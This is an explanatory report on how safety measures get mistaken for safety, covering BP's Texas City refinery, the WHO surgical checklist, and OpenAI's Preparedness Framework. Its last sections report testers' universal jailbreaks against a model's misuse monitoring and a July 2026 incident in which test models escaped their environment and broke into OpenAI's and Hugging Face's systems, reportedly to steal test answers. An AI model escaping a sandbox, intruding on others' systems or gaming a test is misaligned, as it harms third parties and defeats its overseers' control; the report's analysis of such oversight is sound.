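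In 2002 a new site director found the equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years and warned of a major accident. It also found that the refinery's personal safety record was excellent but its process safety was deficient. BP's managers therefore had written notice of the difference between personal and process safety nearly three years before the explosion.

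Three major accidents in 2004 killed three workers and caused a $30 million fire. That November, managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. A business plan dated March 15, eight days before the blast, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

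While these warnings were arriving, BP's refining executives asked for another 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's manager objected and won back less than half of it.

The two investigations reached different but compatible conclusions about BP's spending on safety. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had impaired process safety. The Baker Panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety. But its terms of reference kept it from investigating the causes of the explosion, and it said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funds to save money. Both conclusions can be true because executives can demand a 25% cut to every budget without intending to leave a level gauge unrepaired.

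### How the injury rate became evidence about explosions

The recordable injury rate is the number of reportable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The official American version leaves out deaths. BP included them in its version but counted a death the same as any other injury. Under either version, a tower could overflow every month without raising the rate, as long as nobody got hurt.

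Under the refinery's bonus plan, half of the payout depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the recordable injury rate was the plan's only safety measure.

In July 2004, four months after the $30 million fire, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". They presented plans to enforce work rules more strictly but had none to address the decline in process safety. On March 17, 2005, the refinery's manager summarized the consultants' alarming survey for supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The manager also thanked the supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to raise the bonuses.

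According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The injury rate could not measure the danger, yet the leaders treated its improvement as a reason not to do more about a problem they knew of.

There is also some evidence of withdrawn effort, the *w* of the earlier example. The refinery kept a list of repairs and other process-safety tasks that managers had agreed to complete. It completed 95 percent of them in 2002, but by 2004 the completion rate had fallen to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline came after the rate was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. Other problems may have contributed, but managers evidently had less reason to finish the tasks once these no longer counted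 towards their bonuses.

BP's executives seem to have believed what they said. The Baker Panel found that they mistook the improving injury rate for a sign of acceptable process safety, and learned only after the explosion that the two were unrelated. They had a sensible reason to care about personal safety, since 70 percent of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003 involved driving. They were also reassured by new engineering standards, which they had approved and thought were addressing the risk of explosions.

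BP as a whole is less able to claim ignorance. In 2004, three BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons from a fire and other failures at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. They wrote that traditional measures such as days away from work are not good indicators of process safety.

The regulator, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left fewer inspectors for plants that might explode. It had visited Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without recognizing the danger. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million.

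The injury rate cannot fully explain the explosion. BP made most of the cuts earlier, for financial reasons, and would probably have made them whatever the rate had been. The intervention its leaders considered might not have repaired the gauge or moved the trailers in time. Investigators working backwards from an explosion will also notice the warnings that came true. The Baker Panel found serious process-safety deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries, but the other four had not suffered a disaster like this one.

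Heinrich's advice might have helped if BP had applied it to the right accidents. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack eight times in earlier years, and the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's restarts over five years. These were the harmless accidents at the base of a triangle with an explosion at its top. BP investigated only two of the eight releases as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of its databases.

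### What the larger datasets show

Later studies of many more workplaces support Heinrich's triangle more than Texas City would suggest. Yorio and Moore used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine that had more accidents of a given severity in one year was more likely to have a death the next.

Each additional permanently disabling injury at a mine multiplied the odds of a death there the following year by 6.6, and each additional accident without injury raised them by 8 percent. This is roughly the pattern Heinrich would have expected. But big mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and for the other types of accident, the increases fell to 37 percent for each disabling injury and 2 percent for each accident without injury.

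Ordinary injuries, which make up most of a recordable injury rate, then had no measurable effect. Yorio and Moore caution that adjusting for mine size may have hidden part of the effect. When they measured severity by the number of working days lost to injuries, they found a clearer triangle. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none, even after the researchers adjusted for hours worked. They concluded that reducing minor accidents should reduce deaths by an unknown amount, but that no fixed ratio exists.

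About three-quarters of the accidents without injury in this study were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, many of which could easily have killed someone. Accidents without injury predicted deaths, plausibly because most of them came from a hazard that kills miners. The nearest equivalent at a refinery would be a leak or an overfilled tower, rather than a sprained wrist.

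The study also provides little evidence about disasters. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, so an explosion that killed 20 miners would count the same as a fall that killed one. They did this partly to keep a single catastrophe from distorting the results.

*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) tested whether the pyramid's proportions stay the same when accidents become less frequent, using data from more than 50,000 Chilean companies. The change was statistically significant but small enough for the paper to conclude that the pyramid is valid for practical purposes. It recommended using minor accidents as an indicator of a firm's overall safety.

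Such a result is compatible with what happened at Texas City. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 plants together have 3,000 minor injuries and 100 major ones a year. Ladders, vehicles and other everyday hazards cause the minor injuries and 98 of the major ones, and explosions cause the other two. The plants then halve their everyday hazards.

| Invented example | Minor injuries | Major injuries, everyday hazards | Major injuries, explosions | Minor injuries per major injury |
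|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3,000 | 98 | 2 | 30.0 |
| Everyday hazards halved | 1,500 | 49 | 2 | 29.4 |
| Everyday hazards halved, explosion danger doubled | 1,500 | 49 | 4 | 28.3 |

In the second row, the danger of an explosion has not changed, but major injuries fall by almost half along with minor ones, and the ratio between them hardly changes. Anyone who looked only at the totals would reasonably conclude that the triangle works. In the third row, the danger of an explosion has doubled, perhaps because the plants paid for their new handrails out of the maintenance budget, but the totals still look much like a triangle.

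The ratio therefore mostly reflects the most common hazards. If falls and vehicles are the main concern, a safety official choosing which of 100 plants to visit could sensibly start with those with the most injuries, but the manager of a single refinery can't use injury numbers to decide whether to repair a level gauge. At Texas City, the injury rate improved between 2002 and 2004 while the number of leaks rose from 399 a year to 607.

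### Separate measures for process safety

When it approved its report on the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on BP to adopt new safety indicators and to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The Baker Panel also wanted two kinds of separate indicators. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as leaks. Leading indicators, such as the share of safety equipment overdue for inspection, are meant to give a warning before a failure. The panel added that equipment can still fail when every inspection is up to date, so a good score on these measures is also only a minimum.

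BP had begun to change its bonuses by then. In 2005 Texas City introduced a measure called "Great Days", which BP's other American refineries adopted the next year. At most of them, a great day was one without a recordable injury, an environmental incident or an incident affecting the community. The panel thought this still had more to do with personal safety than with process safety. It preferred another measure, the share of completed process-safety tasks from a refinery's audits.

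That measure is also flawed, because staff can mark a task as complete before it is done. At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, auditors in 2005 found that staff had marked a task as complete although nobody had tested the fire-fighting water systems in two units. The auditors wrote that staff had closed the item "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". This gap between policy and practice is a simple form of decoupling. The problem dated back to at least 2002, when auditors at Cherry Point again raised two tasks that staff had marked as complete. In 2005, the refinery added completed audit tasks to its bonus plan, which gave staff a further reason to mark tasks as complete early.

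The wider industry agreed on a set of indicators in 2010, when the American Petroleum Institute published its Recommended Practice 754, which sorts them into four tiers. The top two count leaks of dangerous material, divided by severity. The third counts close calls, such as a process that exceeds its safe limits, and the fourth covers a plant's own checks on maintenance, training and similar work. The institute draws the tiers as a triangle like Heinrich's, but everything in it concerns process safety. A tower that repeatedly overfilled would probably show up in the third tier.

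No study appears to have shown that the new indicators have prevented explosions. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the Chemical Safety Board has successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City. That is good evidence that companies and regulators acted on the advice, but it doesn't show how much safer refineries became.

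In 2022 a chemical release and fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites that the Baker Panel had reviewed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) quotes the agency's statement, in its report on the accident, that everyone in the chemical industry should know about Texas City. A single accident can't show that the indicators failed. A fairer test would compare leaks at plants that adopted the indicators early with leaks at similar plants that adopted them late. It would also need to check that the early adopters had not simply become better at recording leaks.

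## The surgical safety checklist, which worked in some hospitals and not in others

Hospitals operate on so many people that researchers can judge a safety rule by counting deaths before and after it is introduced, whereas refinery explosions are too rare to count this way. Researchers have done this in several countries for the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, a one-page list that operating teams go through aloud, with conflicting results.

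### Nineteen items and three pauses

The WHO launched the checklist in 2008 as part of a campaign that, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, aimed to identify "minimum standards" of surgical care for every country. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe its 19 items, which the team covers in three pauses:

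- At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, staff confirm who the patient is, what the operation is and where on the body it will be. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is working.
- At the "time out", before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role and the team confirms the patient and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention what might go wrong. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
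- At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Some checklist items are simple facts, and others are there to make people talk. Ticking a box can record that a conversation took place, but it can't make anyone speak up. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, said in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the real point is to make everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety. A nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to warn a surgeon who is about to remove the wrong kidney.

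The WHO openly presents its surgical safety checklist as a minimum. It states on the printed form that the checklist is "not intended to be comprehensive" and encourages hospitals to add to it and change it to fit local practice.

### Five studies of what happened to patients

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed another 3,955.

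In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when a government pushed almost every hospital to use a checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The researchers compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals over three months before the change with about 106,000 over three months after it.

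Neither study had a comparison group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, which came closer to a proper experiment. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare specialties that had started using it with those that had not.

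Hospitals in South Carolina could join a programme to introduce the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay et al., 2019) examined 15 years of national records.

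| Study | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals that finished | 3.38% to 2.84% | – |
| South Carolina, 44 other hospitals | 3.50% to 3.71% (not significant) | – |
| Scotland, 2000 to 2014 | 0.76% to 0.46% | – |

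The studies covered different operations and defined deaths and complications differently, so only the changes within each row mean much.

The checklist may still have saved some lives in Ontario. The margin of error for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. If the small fall in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the study had enough patients to detect a reduction close to the one in the first eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half, and it did not find one.

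Other results are also mixed. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, by Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, reports that Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based programme in Michigan, did not reduce complications or deaths. A 2016 review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. A 2026 review of heart surgery, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, still links checklists to fewer complications and deaths, but no large new trial appears to have settled the question.

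### Recorded use and observed use

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations. It is doubtful how much that figure meant.

The clearest evidence comes from a Copenhagen operating room that records video and sound. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, staff had completed 89 percent of the items on the hospital's own 28-item version of the checklist, but the video showed that they had completed 47 percent.

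| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign in) | 87% | 100% |
| Known allergies | 89% | 82% |
| Need for antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count | 100% | 42% |

(The last row covers only operations with a sign out.)

In the video figures, an item counted only if somebody said it aloud during the correct pause. Staff counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound. They also checked the pulse oximeter but rarely mentioned it. The 47 percent therefore understates how much checking they did. Introductions are different because they have to be spoken.

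A compliance rate near 100 percent can be accurate even when staff skip most of the checklist's items, because the rate is usually a share of operations, not of items. In Copenhagen, the teams held a sign-in at all 45 operations but covered only 40 percent of its items on average. A hospital that counted sign-ins would report 100 percent. Ontario's published figure was also a share of operations, and an operating-room nurse from the same hospital often decided whether a team had completed the checklist.

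Some of the Copenhagen ticks were wrong. The records show a sign out at 42 operations, but the video shows one at only 36. One nurse ticked all the boxes on a computer screen, and the typical time out lasted about 40 seconds. Until the study, what the hospital knew about how its staff used the checklist came from those ticks.

This was a single operating room, but observers elsewhere have seen much the same. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) describes a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations there and saw teams carry out an average of 4 of the 13 items. For *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, Vogts, Hannam and colleagues watched 100 operations in New Zealand. Staff covered 56 percent of the sign-in items and 69 percent of the time-out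 items, and almost always skipped the sign-out. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original WHO study in Auckland, so the group was unlikely to be hostile to the checklist.

Reading an item aloud doesn't guarantee that anyone is listening. In *Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery*, surgeons secretly put a mistake, such as the wrong name or the wrong side of the body, into 120 of 1,800 time outs. Their colleagues pointed out 54 percent of the mistakes. An observer checking compliance would probably have marked the other 55 or so time outs as complete.

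### Why Ontario's results were different

In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, Leape argued that the checklist likely failed because it "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Leape pointed to a British study in which teams complied with only 9 percent of the checks after surgery. Ontario had not required any formal team training before public reporting began.

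Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital whose staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations. For those patients, the odds of death were 77 percent lower than before the hospital adopted the checklist, while patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better than before. Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of this pattern. A team is more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death, so some patients with incomplete checklists did badly for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

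Leape's explanation is hard to disprove, like Visa's claim that no breached company had been compliant. To test it fairly, researchers would have to observe how the checklist was used before they knew the patients' outcomes. Ontario's data allow a weaker test. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late, and 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had provided a special programme or training. Even so, given what observers have seen elsewhere, poor use is likely to be a large part of the explanation.

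The study period is a less convincing explanation. Leape thought three months was too short for an effect to appear, but Haynes and colleagues began collecting their second set of data in the first week of checklist use and finished within a few months. Urbach and colleagues left a three-month gap after each hospital's start date and got similar results with longer periods.

Ontario clearly had surgical deaths to prevent, even though its death rate before the checklist was only 0.71 percent, slightly lower than the rate in the eight hospitals afterwards. That rate was low partly because about 61 percent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, which few people die from. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71 percent died before the checklist, nearly twice the 0.9 percent in the four high-income hospitals of the first study. Some of the difference is because Ontario also counted deaths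 after patients had gone home. With the checklist, the death rate among Ontario's hospital-stay patients fell to 1.58 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

The remaining explanation is that the early studies made the checklist look better than it was. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may improve because people are paying attention to them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to their result, but staff knew about the study either way. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them.

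The hospital-by-hospital figures from the first study fit more than one explanation. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as one would expect. At another, staff were already taking all six safety steps the researchers tracked for 94 percent of patients. That share did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork might explain the drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

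The later positive studies also have weaknesses. The 14 hospitals in the South Carolina study chose to join a demanding programme and completed it, so they may already have been better run. Scotland was introducing other safety measures at the same time. Norway's trial is the strongest evidence, but it covered only two hospitals, whose staff knew when they had started using the checklist. Overall, the studies suggest that the checklist helps where staff use it properly, but probably by less than the first study indicated.

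Some of the people in this debate had a stake in the answer. Critics who feared that the Ontario study would do patients a disservice wrote a critique of it, which Longwoods published. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist. The criticism may still be right, and people who do that work know better than most how hospitals introduced the checklist.

### What the more successful programmes did

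In the eight-hospital study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers measured what each hospital was doing badly and told the local leader, and staff then received training. Three of the hospitals also had to change where they gave antibiotics, because patients who got them on the ward often waited too long for surgery. The checklist exposed this fault in the hospitals' routines, and somebody had the authority to fix it. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56 to 83 percent.

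ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organization, describes how a children's hospital raised adherence to its checklist from 30 to 96 percent. Staff helped rewrite the list for their own patients and agreed on what each item meant. The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but never spelled out their role. It later gave the job to the circulating nurse, partly because people may hesitate to raise a concern when the surgeon is asking the questions.

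Leape's favourite example is Michigan's Keystone Project, in which hospitals used a checklist in intensive care as part of an effort to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. To take part, each hospital had to submit data and form a team that included a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader. Its chief executive also had to sign a letter promising to meet the team regularly. The teams spent five months preparing before they changed anything. Leape credits the project with eliminating these infections at 68 hospitals. Keystone Surgery later failed to repeat that success in Michigan's operating rooms, so even a serious programme does not guarantee results.

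Urbach and colleagues observed that, apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists. This supports Leape's view that a list alone is not enough. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the list, since the training might have helped without it.

Leape opposed making the checklist compulsory until its use had become normal. Griffin, an organizer of an early campaign for the checklist, had a similar worry, saying in *National push under way for surgical safety checklist* that a law might make it too prescriptive. Griffin also said that the boxes give people the wrong idea, because the aim is to ask the questions. Ontario's reporting rule rewarded hospitals for a high percentage, which they could achieve without asking many of the questions.

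### Useless ticks and harmful ticks

If a nurse ticks a box for a check that nobody made, the record is misleading, but the patient is no worse off than before the hospital had a checklist. The tick does harm if it leads someone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. For example, a surgeon might stop studying the scans the evening before an operation, expecting the team to review them at the time out. If the team then rushes through the time out in 40 seconds, nobody has looked at the scans properly. The checklist would make surgery more dangerous overall only if skipped checks like this added more risk than the checklist removed.

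Some complications became more common in Ontario after hospitals introduced the checklist. The odds of a complication in day surgery were about two and a half times as high. The share of all patients with a blood clot in a deep vein rose from 0.03 to 0.07 percent, and the share who needed a ventilator rose from 0.08 to 0.12 percent. Urbach and colleagues looked at 17 kinds of complication and many groups of patients, so they were likely to find some differences by chance. The increase in clots is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to see how a checklist would cause clots, and a change in how hospitals coded them could produce the same figures. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94 to 1.78 percent, a larger change in percentage points than the increases in clots and ventilator use combined.

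Before operations with heavy blood loss, staff are supposed to put in enough intravenous lines to replace the blood quickly, and the checklist includes this step. In the eight-hospital study, the share of such patients who had the lines in place fell at six hospitals after the checklist was introduced. The overall figure still rose because one hospital improved from 32 to 100 percent. But the study included only 953 of these operations, and it provides no evidence that the checklist made staff complacent.

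Displacement would mostly show up in checks that are not on the list, which neither study tracked. Leape recalled that as a young surgeon, he prepared for rare operations by writing all the steps on a small card the night before and memorizing them. If surgeons gave up habits like this because the hospital now had an official checklist, patients could lose a useful safeguard without any change in the compliance rate. No study appears to have measured whether this happens.

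There is some reason to doubt that surgical teams often drop other checks because they have a checklist. A payment-card certificate or a clean audit can save a company money by letting it put off further work. A completed surgical checklist allows the team to make the first cut, but teams went ahead without one before hospitals introduced it. The easiest way to save time is to rush the checklist itself, which makes it useless but doesn't necessarily make anything else worse. A hospital with cameras in its operating rooms could test this by recording operations for a few months before and after introducing a new checklist, and comparing how often staff made the checks that were not on it.

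## OpenAI's risk thresholds and two disputed decisions in 2026

Researchers could judge the surgical checklist by counting deaths. The companies that build the most capable AI models have nothing similar to count, because they are trying to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. Instead, they test each model for dangerous abilities and decide in advance which results will require action. They publish these plans in a policy called a safety framework. Its main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

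OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) was still current when outsiders challenged two of the company's decisions in 2026.

### The High and Critical levels

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

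| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
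| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

Any model at the High level needs strong security against theft and tampering. Before releasing a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who get around the refusals.

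High cybersecurity ability also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". A model that is good at breaking into computers could be dangerous inside the company even if no customer ever uses it. The first dispute was about this requirement.

OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. The framework therefore requires the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified those safeguards.

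Automated tests produce the first evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a deeper study. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

The advisory group has less power than the security team that reviews Chromium's code. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and can make a decision without waiting for the group. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The same company therefore writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and stands to lose from any delay.

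The rules also allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

### What a model below the threshold needs

If a model scores below the levels that OpenAI has chosen as warning signs, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High threshold and "recommend no further action". This is a sensible way to ration effort, because OpenAI releases models often, and studying every one as if it could help build a biological weapon would leave less time for those that might.

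But a rule that High models need extra safeguards does not imply that models just below High can do without them. OpenAI does treat any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get it to do more, and it has other safety measures for less severe harms. Still, the framework requires no particular safeguards against severe misuse below the High level, so any further work there depends on someone deciding to do it.

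Above the threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and once the advisory group is confident that they do, it can recommend release. The framework therefore sets a minimum but is also openly intended to be used as a procedure for permitting release. Meta, by contrast, told developers that its Rule of Two was not a finish line. The permission under OpenAI's framework covers only the dangers on the company's list, and is only as reliable as its judgment that the safeguards are sufficient.

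### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model.

OpenAI used three tests. On competition puzzles for security professionals, the model did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On flaws in real web applications, it succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the predecessor. It improved most clearly in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the predecessor completed 8. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High, but the new model passed the threshold on all three tests.

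The system card describes excelling on the three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, since simulated networks lack the defences and clutter of real ones. There was also evidence against the label, as the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attacks that Irregular, an outside security company, gave it to plan and carry out. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that level of capability. It thus acted on a necessary condition as if it were sufficient. The same reasoning can turn a minimum safety rule into permission to proceed, but here it led to more safeguards.

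OpenAI had spent months on the safeguards against misuse, and customers who often used the model for risky security work had to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 60 to 75 percent of the monitoring system's alarms were false.

Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the monitoring, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk sufficiently small, partly because other checks could still catch anyone who used a jailbreak. That judgment attracted less attention than the missing safeguards against misalignment.

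*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without meeting the misalignment requirement. The group argued that the High label had triggered that requirement. It said OpenAI had probably also broken SB 53, a California law in effect since January that requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks.

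OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In a note already in the system card, the company had written that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It wrote there that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

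### Two readings of the same table

The framework's cybersecurity table describes the risk at each level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The entry that requires safeguards against misalignment mentions large-scale internal deployment but not autonomy. OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, and a "large-scale monitoring system" covered all the company's ordinary internal use of Codex. On a plain reading of the safeguards column, the Midas Project was right.

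OpenAI's condition does appear in the neighbouring column, where the framework warns that a model with high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around sandboxing or monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. If the safeguard exists to deal with that risk, one can reasonably argue that it applies only when the risk is present. This would also explain why the requirement appears under cybersecurity and not under biology.

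Other parts of the framework make OpenAI's reading harder to accept. A second table, about long-range autonomy itself, calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report whenever a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI could point out that the table lists this report under the heading "Potential response", which is weaker than a requirement.

An appendix lists arguments that such a report could use, including that the model lacks autonomous capability, and suggests supporting this argument with evaluations of long-range autonomy. On this evidence, OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by making that case in a report that the advisory group could examine, but a lack of autonomy did not excuse it from writing the report.

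OpenAI would have had trouble making that case. The system card says that OpenAI had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models use a command line. OpenAI would also have had trouble arguing instead that it was supervising the model closely, because its monitoring reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI itself wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

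The company also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. It applied that standard only to cyber ability, the one danger of the two for which it had safeguards ready. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI says expert judgments, including the advisory group's, supported its conclusion about autonomy.

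Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies. Nolan also asked the California Attorney General's office, which said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator appears to have announced a finding since.

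"Ambiguous drafting" fairly describes the cybersecurity table but is a weaker explanation for the missing safeguards report. Drafts and internal comments from before April 2025 could show whether OpenAI had always meant the requirement to depend on autonomy. Without them, the public knows only that the company announced the narrower meaning and the launch in the same document. Someone at OpenAI had evidently noticed the problem before the release, when the company could still have amended the framework or delayed the model.

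### The July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated test environment. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models got out and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. The other, a more capable research model that only OpenAI used, was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

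Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had been trying to steal the answers to the test. Several experts thought the models had shown Critical ability, which would require OpenAI to halt development under the framework. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the definition and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

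A model can reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. A single incident could hardly prove that a model can do this, and Johnston, who thought the threshold had probably been crossed, acknowledged that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This is closer to what happened, since the models had a test to solve and worked out for themselves that breaking into another company would help. But the framework does not define how new the attack must be or how well defended the target must be.

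OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It said it was reviewing an unprecedented incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. In its first public statement, OpenAI had promised to take the completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

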